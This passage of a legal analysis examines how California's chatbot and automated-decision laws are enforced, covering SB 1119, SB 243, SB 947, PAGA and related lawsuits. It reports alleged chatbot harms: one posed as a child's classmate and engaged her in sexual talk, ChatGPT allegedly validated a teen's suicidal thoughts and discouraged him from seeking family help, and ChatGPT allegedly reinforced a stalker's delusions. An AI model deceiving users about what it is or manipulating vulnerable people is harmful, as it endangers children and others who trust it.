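SB 1119 sets stricter conditions for private lawsuits than for public enforcement. A family that sues over a financial loss must claim more than $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". If a chatbot persuaded a child to spend $600 on gifts for it, the parents could not sue for that loss, but a prosecutor could still seek a penalty. Under SB 243, by contrast, a successful plaintiff receives at least $1,000 for a violation.

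Some of these limits followed complaints from industry. In the summer, TechNet objected to "three overlapping enforcement pathways, two of them private", all of which could arise from one conversation with a minor. At that time, the bill listed punitive damages for both families and prosecutors. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows Assembly amendments on 17 and 28 August, and the final text no longer mentions punitive damages. It does allow "any other relief the court deems proper", which plaintiffs could cite to argue for them.

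The final act also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, so a child can no longer claim the $1,000 minimum for breaches of those duties. A child can still sue under SB 243, and claim the minimum, over the duties that protect every user, including the suicide protocol.

SB 1119 has no urgency clause, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new safety duties do not start until 1 July. In the six months between, neither act would require break reminders for minors or specific measures against sexually explicit material.

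SB 1119 brings back audits, with a first deadline of January 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. An injured family may therefore know much less about the auditor's findings than the attorney general does.

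### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

In early December 2026, Nadeze Connelly filed suit in Los Angeles against Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the companion app PolyBuzz. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, where a chatbot posing as a classmate engaged the girl in sexual conversation (Barmann, 2026, *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*). Connelly claims negligence, product liability and a violation of "California's chatbot law". That law is probably SB 243, because SB 1119's safety duties have not taken effect.

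The allegations support some claims under SB 243 better than others. The girl's therapy is good evidence of injury, and she allegedly indicated in an early chat that she was under 13, which could establish that Cloud Whale knew she was a minor. But SB 243's rule on sexual material covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a written description of sex may fall outside it. If the app did not disclose that the "classmate" was an AI, that breach could be easier to prove. Google would presumably deny that running an advertisement and an app store makes it an operator.

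SB 1119 deletes the duties towards known minors and contains nothing about claims over earlier breaches, so the defendants could argue that this part of the suit lapses in January. Connelly's negligence and product-liability claims do not depend on SB 243 and would continue either way.

Most of the best-known chatbot suits rest on those older claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August, before SB 243 became law, so their case concerns whether OpenAI was negligent and ChatGPT was a defective product. In the Florida case that Padilla cited, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let a product-liability claim proceed. The parties later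 settled.

Some newer suits also rely on older law. A woman suing as Doe alleged in 2026 that ChatGPT had reinforced a stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists claims for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and breach of the UCL, but none under SB 243. SB 243 lets any injured "person" sue, so Doe would not have to be a user. But she would have trouble showing a breach, because the act does not require companies to stop a chatbot from encouraging violence against someone else.

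### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Chatbot companies might answer such claims by arguing that the AI produced the harmful words on its own, so no person or company was responsible. AB 316, a 2025 law, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system from making that argument. The nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack also invokes this law.

AB 316 does not create a right to sue or make the defendant automatically liable, so a plaintiff still has to prove every element of a negligence, product-liability or SB 243 claim. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly at fault. In a case about a suicide, for example, an operator could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously, but it could present evidence that the user would have died even without the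 conversations.

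## Automated-decision bills: public enforcers in place of private suits

California's chatbot laws let injured users sue, but legislators have taken the opposite approach to automated decision systems (ADS). An ADS is software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person, such as whom to hire or dismiss. At least three of the five main ADS bills since 2023 let individuals sue at some stage, but amendments removed that right from all three.

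### AB 331 and AB 2930

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 (2023) dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when automated tools contribute to unjustified treatment of people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The original bill let "a person" sue a tool's developer or its deployer, the organisation using it, from January 2026. The amended text, LegiScan's *CA AB331*, gave that power to "certain public attorneys" instead, including the attorney general. They had to give the company 45 days' notice before seeking an injunction, so that it could correct the violation. The Civil Rights Department could seek fines of up to $10,000 in its own proceedings.

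AB 331 failed, and Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. According to a digest on Vote Smart, a site that tracks legislators, public attorneys and the Civil Rights Department would have enforced the bill. The civil penalty of $25,000 per violation would have applied only to violations involving algorithmic discrimination, so a company that broke only the bill's other rules could have been sued but not penalized.

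Amendments in August 2024 limited AB 2930 to employment, so it no longer covered tenants rejected by a landlord's software. They also left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department alone. The bill did not reach a final Senate vote before the session ended on 31 August.

### AB 1018 and the Unruh Act

Bauer-Kahan's third bill, AB 1018, again covered many fields, including housing, education and health care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* lists the bill's enforcers as the attorney general, other public prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner, each within its jurisdiction. They could sue developers, deployers and the outside auditors who would check the systems. A judge could award up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1018*.

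That clause did not mention private plaintiffs, but the bill's version of 10 April 2025 might have given them another way to sue. That version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), would have amended section 51 of the Civil Code, the Unruh Civil Rights Act. The act forbids businesses to discriminate against customers, including tenants and borrowers. Victims can sue under section 52 for up to three times their actual damages, with a minimum of $4,000, plus legal fees.

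CalChamber (2025) objected that month to the Unruh change and to new standards on "disparate impact". A practice has a disparate impact if it applies one rule to everyone but hurts some groups more than others. California judges generally require proof of intentional discrimination under the Unruh Act, and that proof is hard to find when software makes the decision.

Section 52 already allows private suits for violations of section 51, so it would probably have allowed them for any new kind of discrimination added there. If the addition covered disparate impact, a rejected tenant could have sued for at least $4,000 without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Unruh Act does not apply to employment, so a rejected job applicant could not have sued this way. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1018 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that the amendment to section 51 was still in the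 text on 1 May. CalChamber repeated its objection in June.

AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50–16, but Senator Wiener had it moved to the Senate's inactive file on 13 September 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The Orange County Business Council reported in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the bill came back in August 2026 with amendments that narrowed it substantially. FastDemocracy (2026), a bill tracker, lists more amendments on 28 August and an order to third reading, the stage before a floor vote, on 30 August. Its history of the bill stops there, a day before the session ended, so it is unclear whether the Senate voted.

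### SB 7 and its veto

Senator Jerry McNerney's two bills dealt only with the workplace. SB 7 (2025), the "No Robo Bosses Act", required employers to tell workers about their automated decision systems (ADS) and to have a human review any dismissal based mainly on an ADS's output. The Senate version let injured workers or their representatives sue, along with the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7*.

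The Assembly removed the workers' right to sue. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) shows that it also changed the penalty from $500 per violation to a flat $500. Both changes were in the text by 5 September 2025, and the Assembly passed the bill 45–17 on 11 September. The analysis still quotes a business coalition's objection to "a new private right of action", which the bill no longer contained.

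Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes his main objections, which were that the bill required notices for even "the most innocuous tools" and that its limits on using customer ratings were too broad. He did not mention penalties or lawsuits in the quoted passages. The bill that reached him did not allow private suits, so they cannot explain the veto.

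McNerney's next bill, SB 947, is better evidence. It dropped the advance notices and, eventually, the limits on customer ratings. The version Newsom signed had the same enforcers as SB 7 and a slightly tougher penalty. The duties he had criticised had changed much more than the enforcement clause.

### How SB 947 lost the right to sue

By April 2026, SB 947 again let workers sue for damages, a right that McNerney had given up the year before.

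| Version | Who could sue | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7, early draft | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers or their representatives | $500 per violation |
| SB 7, final (September 2025) | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 |
| SB 947, 22 April 2026 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers | $500 |
| SB 947, 4 June 2026 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers or their union | $500 per violation |
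| SB 947, 16 June 2026 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 per violation |
| SB 947, final (September 2026) | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 per violation |

The 4 June version let a worker seek punitive damages and legal fees as well as damages for the loss. At a hearing on 10 June, Chris Micheli of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, called this right to sue "aggressive" and noted that the Assembly had removed it from SB 7. Assemblymember Chris Ward asked how the new bill would meet the governor's objections. McNerney replied that he wanted to protect workers without opening the way to "massive lawsuits" and was willing to reconsider the private right of action. The exchange appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2026).

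Six days later, McNerney removed the provision on workers' suits. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) lists the 16 June changes as the author's own amendments, and the digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the words about workers' suits were dropped then. "That was a big one," McNerney told the next committee on 23 June, according to a CalMatters transcript. He gave the risk of litigation as his reason, and presumably also wanted to avoid a second veto.

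Deleting the private right of action from SB 947 did not win over the bill's opponents. CalChamber's Andrea Lynch thanked McNerney on 23 June but still opposed the bill, mainly because it covered independent contractors and gave workers broad access to data. The Civil Justice Association also remained opposed. In 2024, by contrast, CalChamber became neutral on the rodenticide bill AB 2552 as soon as its private right of action was removed. The deletion also had little visible effect on the Senate, which passed SB 947 29–9 in May with private suits and 28–10 in August without them.

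Further amendments on 21 August removed independent contractors from the bill, postponed its start to 1 July 2027 and allowed, rather than required, the Labor Commissioner to enforce it. Business groups were still unhappy. After the final votes, the California Farm Bureau complained of compliance burdens and legal risk in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026).

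The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 before and after the change. Its witness at both hearings, Ivan Fernandez, concentrated on human review of dismissals and did not defend the right to sue. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from McNerney's office, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, urged Newsom to sign the bill and spoke only about human oversight. The unions seem to have decided that the new duties were worth having even if workers could not enforce them directly.

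Leaving enforcement to public agencies was a considerable risk. At the hearing on 10 June, a union witness on another bill cited an audit that had found 47,000 overdue wage claims at the Labor Commissioner's office, where decisions took an average of 854 days. Sara Flocks, also of the federation, told legislators that California's strong labour laws did not matter if nobody enforced them.

Bills allowing private suits were still politically possible in 2026. On 28 August, the Senate passed AB 1883, a workplace-monitoring bill with a private right of action. Newsom signed SB 1119, which lets families sue over chatbots, twenty days before he signed SB 947.

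### A worker dismissed by software

From July 2027, SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision and must give the employee written notice.

The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a software developer in California whose employer's system dismissed him because of faulty data. He missed three weeks' pay before the employer resolved the mistake. Suppose the same thing happens in 2028 to an employee who earns $2,000 a week, and the employer also fails to send the notice:

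- lost pay: 3 × $2,000 = $6,000
- penalty for relying solely on the ADS: $500
- penalty for the missing notice, if it counts as a second violation: $500

The employee cannot sue for the $6,000 under SB 947. The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue a citation or sue, and public prosecutors can sue too. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets them seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees "as part of any such action for damages", but the act does not explain how damages would reach the employee. Under the Labor Code's general rule, money that public prosecutors recover goes first to paying workers the wages and damages they are owed. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, says that the Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement.

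GovBuddy summarises the act as allowing workers to bring civil actions, but the act gives them no such right. The summary may be based on an earlier version. This discrepancy is a good reason to read the enforcement clause itself.

SB 947 makes a public enforcer's case easier to prove. Once the enforcer shows that the employer used an automated decision system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Without this provision, the enforcer might have to reconstruct how the decision was made from software and records that only the employer controls.

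SB 7's $500 penalty is unlikely to deter a large employer. The maximum in the 2025 version of AB 1018 was fifty times higher. Damages are a more serious threat, but only if a public office has time to bring the case. The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that enforcing SB 7 would cost at least $603,000 in the first year, and more if it received over "a few dozen" complaints annually, in a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers.

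### The Private Attorneys General Act

Employees may still be able to pursue the penalty themselves. The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) of 2003 lets an employee sue on California's behalf for civil penalties that the state's labour agency could collect for a breach of the Labor Code. The employee can sue even if the section that the employer broke contains no private right of action.

SB 947 appears to meet these conditions. It is part of the Labor Code, it sets a civil penalty, and the Labor Commissioner, who belongs to the labour agency, can collect that penalty through a citation. Nothing in the act excludes PAGA.

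An employer would argue that legislators deliberately took enforcement away from workers in June 2026. That history is strong evidence that workers cannot sue for damages themselves, but weaker evidence that they cannot bring a PAGA claim, which belongs to the state and seeks only penalties. No court could have ruled on the question yet, because the act is not in force.

The employee must first notify the labour agency and the employer. Under a 2024 reform, employees receive 35% of the penalties and the state receives the rest, so a single $500 penalty would bring the employee $175. But a PAGA plaintiff can also claim penalties for colleagues who suffered the same violation. If an employer dismissed 400 people solely on the output of an ADS, the sums would be:

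- total penalties: 400 × $500 = $200,000
- employees' share: 35% × $200,000 = $70,000, or $175 each
- state's share: $130,000

A judge can reduce these amounts, but a successful plaintiff also recovers legal fees, which could make the case worthwhile for a lawyer. Employers could therefore still face group litigation under SB 947, though for much less money than the June version would have allowed.

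The Unfair Competition Law is less useful to a dismissed employee because it does not allow damages, and pay for weeks the employee did not work probably does not count as restitution.

### Discrimination and wrongful termination

An employee whose dismissal was discriminatory can sue for full damages under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), which forbids employers to treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. After filing a complaint with the Civil Rights Department and obtaining a right-to-sue notice, the employee can seek lost pay, compensation for distress, punitive damages and legal fees. SB 947 leaves this right intact. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, explain how the rules against discrimination apply to automated-decision systems (ADS).

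FEHA covers disparate impact, so an employee does not always have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. It also protects job applicants, whereas SB 947 requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring system after finding that the system, which had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés, excluded women. If a California employer rejected a woman through such a system, she could sue under FEHA, but she could not complain under SB 947 that no human had reviewed the decision.

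A dismissed employee would have difficulty proving a disparate-impact claim under FEHA. SB 947 entitles the employee to a description of their own data, but the claim needs evidence about how the system treated other people, which the employee would probably have to obtain from the employer during the lawsuit. SB 947 requires the employer to prove its compliance only in cases under that act, so this rule would not help with a FEHA claim.

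The software developer would have had no claim under FEHA if the faulty data had nothing to do with a protected characteristic, but he might have tried a common-law claim for wrongful termination. California courts allow such claims when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy set out in a statute, even if the statute gives the employee no right to sue.

After July 2027, an employee in his position could argue that SB 947 expresses such a policy against firing by software alone. The employer would reply that legislators considered a provision allowing damages suits in this situation and deleted it. An employee fired for asking to see their data would have a stronger case, because SB 947 expressly forbids that retaliation and judges have long allowed wrongful-termination claims by employees punished for using their statutory rights.
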